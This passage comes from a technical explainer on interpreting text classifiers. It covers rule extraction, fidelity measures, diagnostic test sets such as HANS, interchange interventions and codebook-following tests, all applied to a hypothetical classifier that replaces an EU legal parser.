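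The rules reproduced the network's labels with an average F-score of 0.80. Precision was 0.95 and recall 0.69, so the rules nearly always agreed with the network when they assigned a class but missed about three in ten of its assignments. Some rules are very simple. One assigns a post to the space class if the word "space" counts towards the predicted class, and it was right for 116 of 118 posts. A rule for electronics has nine conditions. The post must contain "used" and lack "key", "medication" and six other words. Requiring those words to be absent helps to exclude posts about cryptography and medicine. Word scores could not have revealed this rule, because an absent word always scores zero.

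The 0.80 figure is probably too high. Sushil and colleagues learned the rules from the network's labels on the test posts, scored them on the same posts, and kept the best of many runs. The rule learner also received signs that depend on the predicted class, which can partly reveal that class. In a later paper, *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020), Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans learned rules from the training texts and scored them on new ones.

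The 2020 paper also used a planted rule. The team assembled documents from sentences in hospital notes and labelled a document "septic" if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, none of them negated. The extracted rules could include short word sequences with gaps, which can capture a phrase like "no signs of infection". One network labelled 95.5% of the documents correctly, but even with the best of three word-scoring methods, only 35% of its top-scoring words were among those that had determined the label, so rules built from such scores can start from the wrong words.

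The rule learner can also cause low fidelity. Geng and colleagues include an artificial test in which the label depends on whether exactly one of two input numbers is above a half. C5.0, a standard program for learning decision trees, reproduced only 53% of the network's labels, while their own method reproduced 90%. Neither input alone helps predict the label, so a program that adds one condition at a time has no good first condition to choose.

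### Generated rules beside expert rules

In *It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire*, Tang and Surdeanu (2022) compared extracted rules with rules that experts had written for the same task, relation extraction. This is the task of deciding how two named things in a sentence are related. In "John was born in France", for example, the relation is place of birth.

The network has three components. The first decides whether a sentence contains a relation, using a vector for the whole sentence. The second marks the important words, and the third predicts the relation from the vectors of those words and of the two names. The expert rules matched about a fifth of the training sentences that contained a relation, and the network learned to mark the words those rules used. For the other sentences, the training program tried several sets of words and kept the one that gave the correct relation the highest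 score.

A separate program turns each prediction into a rule. In "John's daughter, Emma, likes swimming", the network predicts that Emma is John's child and marks "daughter". The program then finds the shortest path from "daughter" to each name in the sentence's dependency tree. The resulting rule requires the word "daughter", a person linked to it as possessor, and a second person linked to it by the other path. The rule assigns the relation "child" to any new sentence that meets these conditions.

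The table gives scores against human labels on two collections of sentences, TACRED and CoNLL04.

| System | TACRED: precision / recall / F1 | CoNLL04: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 72.0 / 69.1 / 70.5 | 83.0 / 76.3 / 79.5 |
| Expert rules | 85.9 / 24.2 / 37.8 | 81.8 / 17.1 / 28.2 |
| Rules generated from training sentences | 49.4 / 30.3 / 37.5 | 66.1 / 27.7 / 39.1 |
| Rules generated from test sentences | 59.7 / 55.0 / 57.3 | 68.0 / 50.2 / 57.8 |
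| Expert rules and test-sentence rules together | 65.3 / 71.6 / 68.3 | 68.5 / 59.7 / 63.8 |

On TACRED, the expert rules rarely fire but are usually right when they do, while about half of the extractions made by the rules generated from training sentences are wrong. Comparing F1 alone would miss this difference, because the two sets of rules have almost the same F1.

The rules from test sentences do much better, partly because each was built from a sentence it was later tested on. The program used only the network's predictions for those sentences, not the human labels, but a rule made from a sentence will usually fit that sentence. The rules from training sentences better show how well extracted rules transfer to new text. They transfer poorly because they match only exact words, so a rule that requires "daughter" doesn't match a sentence that says "son" instead.

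Tang and Surdeanu conclude that generated and expert rules complement each other. This result follows at least partly from their method, because the program skips every sentence that an expert rule already matches. They also report that the expert rules and the training-sentence rules together reach a recall of 63.0% on TACRED, although their separate recalls add up to only 54.5%. Pooling the rules' answers could not raise recall above that sum, so either a figure is wrong or the combination involved more than pooling.

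This method is attractive for an office with an old parser because it produces rules in the parser's own format. But the network supplies only the marked words and the label. The grammatical conditions come from the dependency tree, so a generated rule that requires "Operators" to be the subject of "keep" is not evidence that the network used that grammatical relation. The marked words are also an incomplete record of what the network's prediction depends on. Tang and Surdeanu call their explanations faithful because the relation component uses only those words, but each word's vector also carries information from the rest of the sentence.

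They also measured how well various explanations matched the words in the expert rules. Their own network reached an F1 of 96% on TACRED, as one would expect after training on such words. LIME reached 32%, and marking every word between the two names reached 78%. LIME may have scored low because it explained the network poorly or because the network relied on other words. The scores in the table also don't show how closely the generated rules follow the network, because they measure accuracy against human labels.

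### J-Miner's rules over internal variables

Extracted rules can refer to what a classifier computes internally instead of to words in the text. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such rules in *J-Miner*. They fine-tuned a 0.8-billion-parameter language model separately for each of six two-way classification tasks, such as separating spam from other text messages.

A language model normally turns its last layer's vectors into a score for every word in its vocabulary. J-Miner does this with vectors from earlier layers too. If *h* is the vector at layer *ℓ* for one position in the text, the scores are

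*r* = *U* · Norm(*J*ℓ *h*).

The matrix *J*ℓ estimates how a change at layer *ℓ* affects the last layer, Norm rescales the result, and *U* converts it into word scores. J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring words at each position in each of the last ten layers. Each vocabulary word then becomes a variable, equal to 1 if J-Miner kept the word at any position in any of these layers and 0 otherwise. Gao and colleagues exclude words that name the labels, such as "spam".

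A variable can be on even when its word is missing from the text. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" is on because the model's vector for "soooo" gives "amazing" a high score.

J-Miner ranks the variables by how differently they behave in the classifier's two classes. If variable *v* is on in a share π₁ of the texts that the classifier labels positive and π₀ of those it labels negative, the gap is

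Δ(*v*) = |π₁ − π₀|.

A variable that is on in 80% of one class and 20% of the other has a gap Δ of 0.6. When both classes are weighted equally, the best rule using only that variable has a fidelity of ½ + Δ/2, or 80%.

The final rule adds up the evidence from the top-ranked variables. Each variable *cⱼ* has a weight *wⱼ*, and the label is positive if

*z* = *b* + Σ*ⱼ* *wⱼcⱼ*

is greater than zero. In the sentence about *Twilight*, "amazing" raises the total, but "bad" and "worse" lower it further, and the rule reproduces the classifier's negative label. Gao and colleagues also fitted rules made of "and", "or" and "not" with at most five conditions, which are closer in form to the parser's. Their fidelity was lower, by less than one percentage point on spam and by about six on film reviews and sarcasm.

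Rules with a single variable reproduced 76.7% of the classifiers' labels on average, and rules with 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. For comparison, the team fitted rules of the same additive form to the 16 most informative words in the text itself.

| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Fidelity, 16 internal variables | Fidelity, 16 literal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
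| Sentiment of tweets | 90.5% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 94.8% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews | 94.5% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Toxicity | 85.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 88.8% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Average | 92.0% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

Literal words still did worse than internal variables when the rules could use twice as many of them. Across five tasks, 32 literal words reached 74.6% and 16 internal variables reached 91.6%. The test left out the sarcasm task because too few of its words were common enough. When a variable was on, its own word appeared in the text only about 10% of the time. After the team refitted the rules without the cases where the word appeared, average fidelity was 88.6%, hardly changed from before.

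### What this suggests about keyword rules and grammatical rules

A classifier like these that replaces a short list of keywords probably does not work like the list. The spam classifier is a partial exception, since 32 words reproduced 94% of its labels. Gao and colleagues considered only words that occur in at least 3% of the texts, so longer lists might reproduce the other classifiers' labels better. For example, a dictionary of several hundred rarer insults could match the toxicity classifier more closely than their word rules did.

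The network may still use grammatical rules despite this comparison. The literal-word rules ignore word order and cannot express that one word is the subject of another. They would probably match the EU parser poorly too, because no list of 32 words can replace its agent condition. A network that had learned that condition would need an internal variable that is on for "Operators", "citizens" and "the Council", and such a variable would rarely match its own name in the text. The internal variables J-Miner finds are therefore compatible with a network that uses the parser's conditions.

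A fairer test would include the parser's conditions among the rule learner's candidate variables. For each EU sentence, a program could record the main verb and which of the parser's two conditions hold. Fitting a small rule to the classifier's labels would then show which of these variables help predict the labels. If fidelity is just as high without the agent condition, the labels are no evidence that the classifier uses that condition.

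### NeuroLogic's rules over single neurons

Geng and colleagues also look inside the network, but their method, NeuroLogic, builds conditions from individual neurons. For each neuron and each class, it looks for the threshold *t* that best separates the class from all others. The measure is

purity = (share of the class's texts at or above *t*) + (share of other texts below *t*),

which is 2 for a perfect separation and about 1 for a useless neuron. The method keeps the purest neurons for each class and treats each as a condition that is true when the neuron reaches its threshold. Every combination of true and false conditions that occurs in the class becomes a clause, and the rule joins all the clauses with "or". A decision-tree learner then shortens the result.

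The team applied this to DistilBERT, fine-tuned to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Measured against human labels, rules built on the last layer were 80.58% accurate and the network was 80.59% accurate. Two systems with these accuracies could agree on anywhere from 61% to 100% of the tweets, so their similar accuracy is weak evidence of fidelity.

A lawyer can't interpret a condition such as "neuron 212 is above 0.4". NeuroLogic therefore masks words in the tweet and records which ones make a condition stop holding when they are masked. In the first layers, these were mostly common words such as "the" and "I". In the last layer, the main rule for sadness depended on words like "sad", "lost" and "depression", and on rough positions such as "at the end".

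NeuroLogic's words can therefore be compared with those in EmoLex, a hand-made dictionary of words and the emotions that people associate with them. EmoLex can be used as a rule that labels a tweet sad if it contains any word listed for sadness. The top ten words for sadness in EmoLex and NeuroLogic share four entries: "depression", "lost", "sadness" and "anxiety". EmoLex's list also includes "terrorism" and "feeling", which are poor signs of sadness in a tweet. The F1 score for sadness was 0.50 with NeuroLogic's words and 0.30 with EmoLex's.

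The words are easy to read, but the high accuracy was measured on the rules about neurons. Translating those rules into words probably lost a lot, although an F1 of 0.50 for one emotion and an accuracy of 81% over four are not directly comparable. The last layer is also easy to extract rules from because its neurons feed almost directly into the label. Rules about them therefore describe the final step of the decision and leave out most of what led to it.

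### What fidelity shows about mechanism

High fidelity does not by itself show that the classifier uses the extracted rule, because two accurate systems agree on most texts anyway. Given their accuracies, the classifiers and rules in J-Miner's experiments would agree on about 81% of texts on average if they made their errors independently. The observed agreement of 88.8% is only about eight points higher.

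As a direct check, Gao and colleagues kept the 16 variables for each task but refitted the weights to the human labels instead of the classifier's. Average fidelity was 88.7%, practically the same as before. So fidelity could not distinguish weights fitted to the classifier from weights fitted to the task, and much of the match must come from both systems solving the same problem.

The check is slightly less damaging than it looks. The classifier had trained on three-quarters of the texts used for fitting, so its labels for them were probably almost identical to the human ones. The refitted rule also kept variables that J-Miner had read from the classifier's hidden states and selected using its predictions, so the check tests the weights more than the variables.

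Fidelity on the classifier's mistakes is a sharper measure. A rule that labels these texts correctly will disagree with the classifier, so reproducing a mistake suggests that the rule has more in common with the classifier than being good at the task. The six classifiers made 281 mistakes on the test texts. J-Miner's rules reproduced 66.2% of them, the literal-word rules 50.9%, and the rules refitted to human labels 63.7%. J-Miner's rules reproduced about 90% of the classifiers' correct labels.

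Since the refitted rules reproduced almost as many mistakes, most of J-Miner's advantage over literal words must come from the variables. If the model's vector for a harmless word resembles its vector for "hate", a rule that uses the vector will repeat the model's error. But where the human label is wrong, any sensible rule will seem to copy the classifier's error. Guessing at random between two labels would also reproduce about half of the mistakes, so the literal-word rules' 50.9% is close to chance.

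The same measure can be calculated for the EU parser. The classifier is wrong on 16% of the test sentences, and both systems are wrong on about 8%, so the parser reproduces roughly half of the classifier's mistakes, compared with about 86% of its correct labels. Extracted rules that reproduced clearly more than half of the mistakes would be closer than the parser to what the classifier does.

Another J-Miner experiment shows even more clearly that a rule can get better at reproducing a classifier's labels while misrepresenting the internal states it is supposed to depend on. Gao and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the 16 variables from the text and left the rule unchanged. The small model got all 16 right on only 18% of texts and averaged 3.7 errors per text, yet the rule's fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. When the small model was also trained to predict the classifier's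 labels, its variables became less accurate overall, but fidelity rose again, to 93.3%. Its errors tended to push the total towards the classifier's label.

Changing the text gives more direct evidence. For each text, the team took the variable that contributed most to the rule's total and deleted the words where that variable was active. The classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted in 51% to 74% of texts, depending on the task, compared with 38% to 62% when the same number of words were deleted at random. The variables identify words that matter to the classifier, but the average advantage over random deletion is 12 percentage points, so they are far from fully explaining its decisions.

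### Comparing two rule sets

Extracted rules can be compared with the original rules by counting the conditions they share. This count needs a baseline, because extraction can give different rules for the same network. Sushil and colleagues compared their chosen rules from 2018 with other sets whose F-scores were within 1% of the best. Depending on the class, only 50% to 79% of the individual rules matched exactly, although the sets gave the same answer on 94% to 97% of posts. If two descriptions of one network can share only half their rules, then an overlap of half between the parser's rules and the extracted ones does not show that the network differs from the parser.

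Exact matching is also too strict. Sushil and colleagues learned one set of rules for electronics from the original training posts and another from the same posts after weighting each word by its effect in the network. Each set has 11 rules, and three match exactly. In one near match, both rules require "voltage" and the absence of "people", but one also requires the absence of "space". Comparing individual conditions instead of whole rules would count the two conditions they share.

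Some conditions cannot appear in the extracted rules because they never vary in the data. Every sentence in the EU data contains "shall" or "must", so requiring one of these words does not help a rule-learning program tell the sentences apart, whether or not the classifier relies on them. A researcher should therefore exclude such conditions before counting matches.

Comparing two rules by coverage, meaning the set of texts on which each fires, can reveal a similarity that comparing their conditions would miss. Suppose the parser labels 500 of 1,000 sentences regulatory. A program extracts the rule "the main verb is 'inform', 'ensure', 'keep' or one of 40 others", which fires on 450. The two rules have no condition in common, but if both fire on the same 400 sentences, they overlap on 73% of the 550 sentences that at least one of them covers. Reporting how often the classifier agrees with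 each rule on the texts where that rule fires, as Sushil and colleagues do, also shows which rules matter. We can learn little about the classifier from a rule that fires on only three sentences, even if its conditions are striking.

In this example, the parser and the extracted rule label 150 of the 1,000 sentences differently. The parser labels 100 of these regulatory, and the extracted rule labels the other 50 regulatory. Because there are only two possible labels, the classifier must match either the parser or the extracted rule on each of these sentences, but not both. If it matches the extracted rule on 110 and the parser on 40, the extracted rule's fidelity is higher by (110 − 40)/1,000, or seven percentage points. The other 850 sentences don't affect this difference because the parser and the extracted rule give them the same label.

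The researcher should use sentences that were not used in the extraction, since the program chose its rule to match the classifier on those that were. Splitting the 150 sentences by type also helps. If the classifier matches the verb rule on sentences like the one about the data exchange, it appears to respond to the verb, whereas the parser requires an actor. If it matches the parser on those sentences but not on sentences with unusual verbs, the extracted list of verbs may be too short. Real collections may contain only a few sentences of each type, in which case the researcher has to write more.

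## Tests on inputs where the candidate rules give different answers

If a researcher suspects that the EU classifier responds to typical verbs and not to actors, the most direct test is to give it diagnostic inputs, which are sentences that a verb rule and an actor rule label differently. Explanations help the researcher decide which rules to compare, but they often cannot distinguish between rules that agree on all the available data.

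Both rules accept the sentence "Operators shall monitor the flow". The parser's rule accepts any verb that has an agent noun, while the verb-cue rule accepts only verbs that are common in regulatory sentences, whatever the subject. When LIME deletes "monitor", the sentence loses both its only verb and its typical regulatory verb, so "monitor" would score highly whichever rule the classifier followed. A high score for "Operators" is also ambiguous, because the classifier may be responding to agent nouns, to plural nouns or to whatever word comes first. The rules differ in which property of a word matters, but LIME scores only the word as a whole. A score near zero for "Operators" would be evidence against the parser's rule, though the planted-rule experiments showed that explainers can miss words that decide the label.

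Rule extraction has the same difficulty, because when two cues always occur together, a rule based on either one has the same fidelity. Replacing "monitor" with an unusual verb makes the two rules give different labels, so we can test which one the classifier follows.

### Four invented sentences

The sentences in the table are invented, not taken from EU law. Each contains "shall" and combines an agent noun or a non-agent with a typical or an unusual verb. The typical verb is "monitor", which appears in two of the regulatory sentences that Brandsma and colleagues list as missed by the parser but caught by the classifier.

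| Invented sentence | Agent noun? | Typical verb? | Parser's rule | Verb-cue rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators shall monitor the flow. | yes | yes | regulatory | regulatory |
| The device shall monitor the flow. | no | yes | not regulatory | regulatory |
| Operators shall throttle the flow. | yes | no | regulatory | not regulatory |
| The device shall throttle the flow. | no | no | not regulatory | not regulatory |

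The rules give different answers only on the two middle sentences. The other two are controls, since a classifier that gets either of them wrong is following neither rule. In the next table, R means regulatory and N means not regulatory, and the labels are in the same order as the sentences.

| Classifier's labels | Rule that fits | What the labels reject |
|---|---|---|
| R, N, R, N | agent noun | verb-cue rule |
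| R, R, N, N | typical verb | parser's rule |
| R, N, N, N | agent noun and typical verb | both |
| R, R, R, N | agent noun or typical verb | both |
| R, R, R, R | neither cue matters here | both |

The researcher should run the parser on the sentences before using them. spaCy might tag "throttle" as a noun, or ConceptNet might list "device" as an agent, and either error would make the expected labels wrong.

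The researcher needs to test sentences with many different nouns, verbs and patterns, because one set of four is not enough. A classifier that follows the parser's rule but departs from it at random 16% of the time will match the rule on all four sentences only about half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50). Assuming the same error rates as on the EU test set, out of 50 sentences with a typical verb and no agent, the classifier should label about seven regulatory if it follows the parser's rule and about 40 if it follows the verb cue.

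The result may well be mixed. For example, the classifier might label 95%, 70%, 40% and 5% of the four kinds of sentence as regulatory, in the order of the table. Adding an agent noun would then raise the rate by 25 points with a typical verb and by 35 with an unusual one, an average of 30. Replacing an unusual verb with a typical one would raise it by an average of 60 points. Neither rule describes this classifier, but the verb affects its labels twice as much as the agent noun does.

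A fifth sentence, "The device shall monitor the operators", tests whether grammar matters. The parser rejects it because the agent noun, "operators", is the object. A classifier that accepts any sentence containing an agent noun would accept it. The EU classifier might do this because it uses averaged vectors.

Some real sentences can already help distinguish the candidate rules. The classifier's errors on sentences like the one about the data exchange fit the verb-cue rule, but we cannot tell how strongly it relies on verbs without knowing how many similar sentences it rejected. "It shall inform the Council of any difficulties" is less useful, because a classifier that relied on actors and counted pronouns as actors would give it the same label as one that relied on verbs.

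### HANS, a test set made of diagnostic inputs

The best-known test of this kind comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that networks assumed a premise implies any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer for the same hypothesis if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

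Training on MNLI, the usual dataset, rarely penalized the shortcut. Of its 392,702 sentence pairs, 2,158 supported the shortcut and 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, so a network could learn a separate rule about negation for these pairs and keep the shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues therefore wrote templates to generate 30,000 new pairs, called HANS, covering the general shortcut and two narrower versions. One narrower version assumes that a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The other assumes that a premise implies any complete phrase in its parse tree, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". Each of the three gives the right answer on half of its pairs and the wrong answer on the other half. The team kept the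 sentences plausible and used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar verbs could not explain a failure.

BERT was 84% accurate on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, BERT and three other networks almost always predicted that the premise implied the hypothesis. Their accuracy was nearly perfect where the shortcut worked and mostly below 10% where it failed, compared with 50% for guessing. Crowd workers were only 76% accurate on HANS, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so their errors did not follow the shortcut.

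BERT misclassified every pair in which the subject and object were swapped, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet earlier work had found that BERT does well at subject-verb agreement, which requires distinguishing a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had this information but that training on MNLI did not lead it to use it. Similarly, even if the EU classifier's LEGAL-BERT vectors show which noun is the subject, XGBoost may not have learned to use that information.

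Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data raised BERT's score on HANS sharply. But when the added pairs included none in which a passive premise implied the hypothesis, BERT scored 0% on pairs of that kind. The training data contained many passive premises that did not imply the hypothesis, so BERT may have learned that passive premises never do. Retraining on diagnostic examples can therefore replace one shortcut with another, and only a further set of diagnostic examples will reveal the new shortcut.

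HANS is less complete than the four-sentence design because it never varies word overlap. In all 30,000 pairs, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Failing the test shows that a network does not apply the correct rules of inference. To conclude that word overlap caused the failure, we also need the network's good results on MNLI, which show that it does not answer "implied" to everything.

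BERT still does poorly on pairs where the shortcuts fail. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that a BERT trained on MNLI in the usual way scored 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three sets of these pairs. Their best corrected version reached 65.0% on HANS as a whole, where always answering "implied" would score 50%. Using a larger model may not be enough to solve the problem. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a finding that GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa performed similarly on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI.

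For larger models, the prompt makes a considerable difference. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters and three Mistral models on five NLI test sets, including HANS. The models did poorly on HANS when the prompt contained no worked examples and much better when it contained even one. They also note that developers almost never report NLI results for large language models, so there is little public evidence of how today's leading systems would do.

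Ordinary NLI accuracy cannot fill that gap. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on MNLI sentences with the nouns removed. GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance performance and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%. A model can evidently answer many of these questions without knowing who or what the sentences are about.

### Finding rules that nobody has proposed

HANS tests shortcuts that its designers had thought of, while Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, looks for others. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the training data and again in another. In MNLI, for example, the word "never" is associated with the contradiction label (odds ratio 2.86).

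That association is in the data, and a network need not have learned it. UNMASK therefore takes texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, and checks whether the network still favours the associated label. For patterns that pass, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. The pattern's own program confirms that it has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If *y* is the associated label, the effect on a text *x* is

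Δ*p* = *p*(*y* | rewritten *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x*),

and the average has to be clearly negative for the pattern to count as one the network relies on.

On MNLI, nine of ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Although both models were trained on the same data, RoBERTa did not rely on the contradiction-related patterns that BERT used. On film-review sentiment, no pattern passed.

For the EU classifier, the pattern could be "the main verb is one of these 15". A researcher would start with sentences that contain one of these verbs but that people labelled non-regulatory, and count how often the classifier labels them regulatory. The published results file has the data needed for this count. Rewriting the sentences is riskier with legal text, because replacing "monitor" with "keep an eye on" also changes the length and tone, and the classifier may respond to those changes.

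### Networks that agree on familiar data and differ on new data

Equally accurate networks can differ widely on inputs where the candidate rules disagree. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the same type of network as BERT, to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fitted the training data. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones when the string is read from left to right.

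The string "(())" satisfies both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and "(()" satisfies neither. The training data contained only strings of these two kinds, and every network learned to label new ones with at least 99% accuracy. The team then tested the networks on 1,000 strings like "())(", which satisfy only the counting rule.

Li and colleagues grouped the networks by their answers and found three clusters. One followed the counting rule and another leaned towards the nesting rule. The third, with 18 networks, labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket. Nobody had planned for this rule, and these networks cannot have relied on it for familiar strings, because it mislabels about half of the false ones. Many other networks seemed to pass through a similar stage in training, so Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from that stage and that the 18 networks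 suppress it only on familiar strings.

The clusters are loose, since most networks did not follow either rule on every test string. Of the 270 networks, 66 always followed the counting rule and only three always followed the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, about 130 gave the nesting rule's answer on 10% to 90% of the strings.

No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Two-layer networks tended towards it, and three-layer networks varied widely. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data could also change the share of nesting answers by more than 90 percentage points.

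The first-bracket cluster also suggests a problem with the four invented sentences. If the classifier treats them as unlike anything in its training data, it may label them by a rule it never uses on real legislation. The diagnostic sentences should therefore look as much like EU law as possible. One way to write them is to change a single noun or verb in a real article.

### Which internal signs predicted the rule

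Li and colleagues tried to predict each network's behaviour on the new strings using only how it processed familiar ones. They examined the attention heads at the final position, where the network produces its label. Some heads separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all the others, by giving them more attention or less. They predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule if at least one head did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

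Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a qualifying head gave the nesting answer on more than half of the new strings. But 32% of the networks that leaned towards nesting had no such head, so lacking one was a much less reliable sign that a network did not lean that way.

The next table compares this predictor with two others. Each figure is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is chance. The last column gives results for networks whose combination of depth and weight decay (which keeps weights small) did not appear among the networks used to fit the predictor.

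| Predictor | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For networks with familiar settings, the way a network was built predicted its rule better than its internals did. The figures in that column are also somewhat inflated because they include the one-layer networks, which have no qualifying heads and never follow the nesting rule. Examining the internals was useful for networks with unfamiliar settings, but a score of 0.73 still means many mistakes.

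A second experiment used 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network should move "does" to the front, but one that has learned to move the first auxiliary will move "doesn't". The sign that a network had learned the correct rule was an early head that attended to the main auxiliary. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% mostly followed the correct rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that eight of the other 20 also did, as did 67% of all 79, so knowing about the head improved the prediction only modestly.

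A head can predict the rule without helping to carry it out. In the question experiment, disabling the heads changed almost nothing. In the bracket experiment, the team made every head spread its attention evenly. Nesting answers then became rarer in networks with one type of bracket-tracking head and more common in networks with another, so the second type might have been suppressing them. But the increase appeared only when the team classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When it classified them by their behaviour on the familiar strings, as the prediction does, evening out the attention tended to reduce nesting answers for both types.

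The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. A researcher who tested only those strings might have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered, although changing them had large effects on new strings.

Using this approach on the EU classifier would mean training many classifiers, testing them all on diagnostic sentences and finding an internal sign that separates those that answer differently. For a single classifier, if the diagnostic sentences already exist, it is easier to run the classifier on them. An internal sign could be more useful when nobody can predict which unusual sentences future laws will contain.

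### Swapping part of the network's internal state

Evening out attention disrupts the network in many ways at once. An interchange intervention, which replaces some of the activations from one input with those from another, is more precise because we can work out from the rule what each swap should do. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain activations encode whether the subject is an agent. The researcher can run the classifier on "The device shall monitor the flow" but replace those activations with the ones from "Operators shall monitor the flow". If the classifier follows the parser's rule, the label should change from "not regulatory" to "regulatory".

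The researcher repeats this over many pairs and reports how often the label matches the rule's prediction. Pairs where the label should stay the same are just as important. Replacing the activations for "Operators" with those for "Farmers" should not change the label. Taking the activations for "Operators" from "Operators shall throttle the flow" instead of "Operators shall monitor the flow" should not change it either, unless those activations also carry information about the verb. The method suits the EU classifier because the researcher can make the swap inside LEGAL-BERT and pass the altered average to XGBoost without gradients.

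A simpler version swaps parts of the input. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained a small network to identify the two operations that connect the numbers in a short calculation. Changing the numbers that reveal the second operation should change the network's answer for that operation only. The network identified the new operation in 77% to 100% of cases, depending on the operation. When Gray changed the numbers that reveal the first operation, the answer for the second stayed the same in 94% to 100% of cases. This test shows which inputs each answer depends on, but not how the network calculates it.

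Even swaps of internal states may not identify a single algorithm. Suppose a network stores two values, *A* for "the subject is an agent" and *V* for "the verb is typical", each equal to 1 or 0, and outputs *A*. It seems to follow the parser's rule. But consider another algorithm, which first computes *B*, equal to 1 if exactly one of *A* and *V* is 1, and then answers "regulatory" if exactly one of *B* and *V* is 1. Writing ⊕ for "exactly one of",

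*B* ⊕ *V* = (*A* ⊕ *V*) ⊕ *V* = *A*,

so the two algorithms always give the same label.

Swapping *B* does not distinguish the two algorithms either. For "The device shall monitor the flow", *A* = 0, *V* = 1 and *B* = 1. For "The device shall throttle the flow", *B* = 0. If *B* in the monitoring sentence is changed to 0 and *V* stays at 1, the only stored values consistent with both are *A* = 1 and *V* = 1, so the network outputs "regulatory". The second algorithm predicts the same output, since 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. The network therefore passes every swap test for both algorithms, although they describe different intermediate steps.

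Researchers can respond by limiting how they read values out of the network. If *B* had to correspond to a single direction in the activations, the second algorithm would fail here, because no weighted sum of *A* and *V* always equals *B*. This restriction assumes that networks store conditions in such a simple form, which the swap test cannot establish. To check whether the search is too flexible, researchers can run it on a network with random weights. If it finds the parser's conditions there too, finding them in the trained network is little evidence that the network learned them.

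It may not matter which algorithm is right. Gray acknowledges, citing Méloux and colleagues, that several circuits can implement one function, and claims only to have shown which function the network computes. The office replacing its parser can also settle for knowing the function. Both algorithms in the example make every sentence's label depend only on the agent noun, so an auditor could rely on either description. The difference would matter to someone editing the network, because changing the activations that supposedly hold *B* would have unexpected effects if the network stored *A*.

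### Changing the rules in a prompt

When a language model receives the rules in its prompt, a researcher can change the rules as well as the text. Political scientists write their rules in codebooks, which define each label and list what it includes and excludes. Two codebooks can define the same word differently. Halterman and Keith (2024) point out in *Codebook LLMs* that one project on protests counts rallies in support of a person or cause, while another explicitly excludes them. A model that relies on the everyday meaning of "protest" will assign the same labels under both codebooks.

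Halterman and Keith devised several tests of whether a model follows a codebook, and applied three of them to Mistral-7B and Llama-8B using a codebook on political violence in Pakistan. One test replaces the label names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1, and another attaches the names to the wrong definitions. A model that follows the definitions should sort the texts as before in both tests. Both models did worse, so the label names had been influencing them.

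The third test adds an arbitrary exception. Halterman and Keith added a note to the codebook saying that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. They tested all four combinations of original and altered codebook with original and altered document. The correct label changes only when both are altered. A model that ignores the exception still gets three of the four right, so they required all four answers to be correct. Both models did poorly by this standard.

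Their other results support the same conclusion. After the researchers had removed the rest of the codebook's explanations, Mistral-7B did better when they also removed the definitions and left only the label names. It also labelled a text "rally" when that word appeared in the first sentence, although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

The neutral-name test is fairer than the swapped-name test because it gives the model no misleading names. But a drop in accuracy is still ambiguous, because the model might use the definitions and rely on the names to fill in what the definitions leave unclear, as a human coder would. The elephant test avoids this problem because no label name suggests anything about elephants. However, it covers only one kind of instruction.

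Fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistani data from 0.53 to 0.82. The tuned model agreed more with the human labels but, as in the experiment with moved definitions, did not necessarily follow the codebook more closely. Halterman and Keith used small open models and expected newer ones to exceed these scores quickly.

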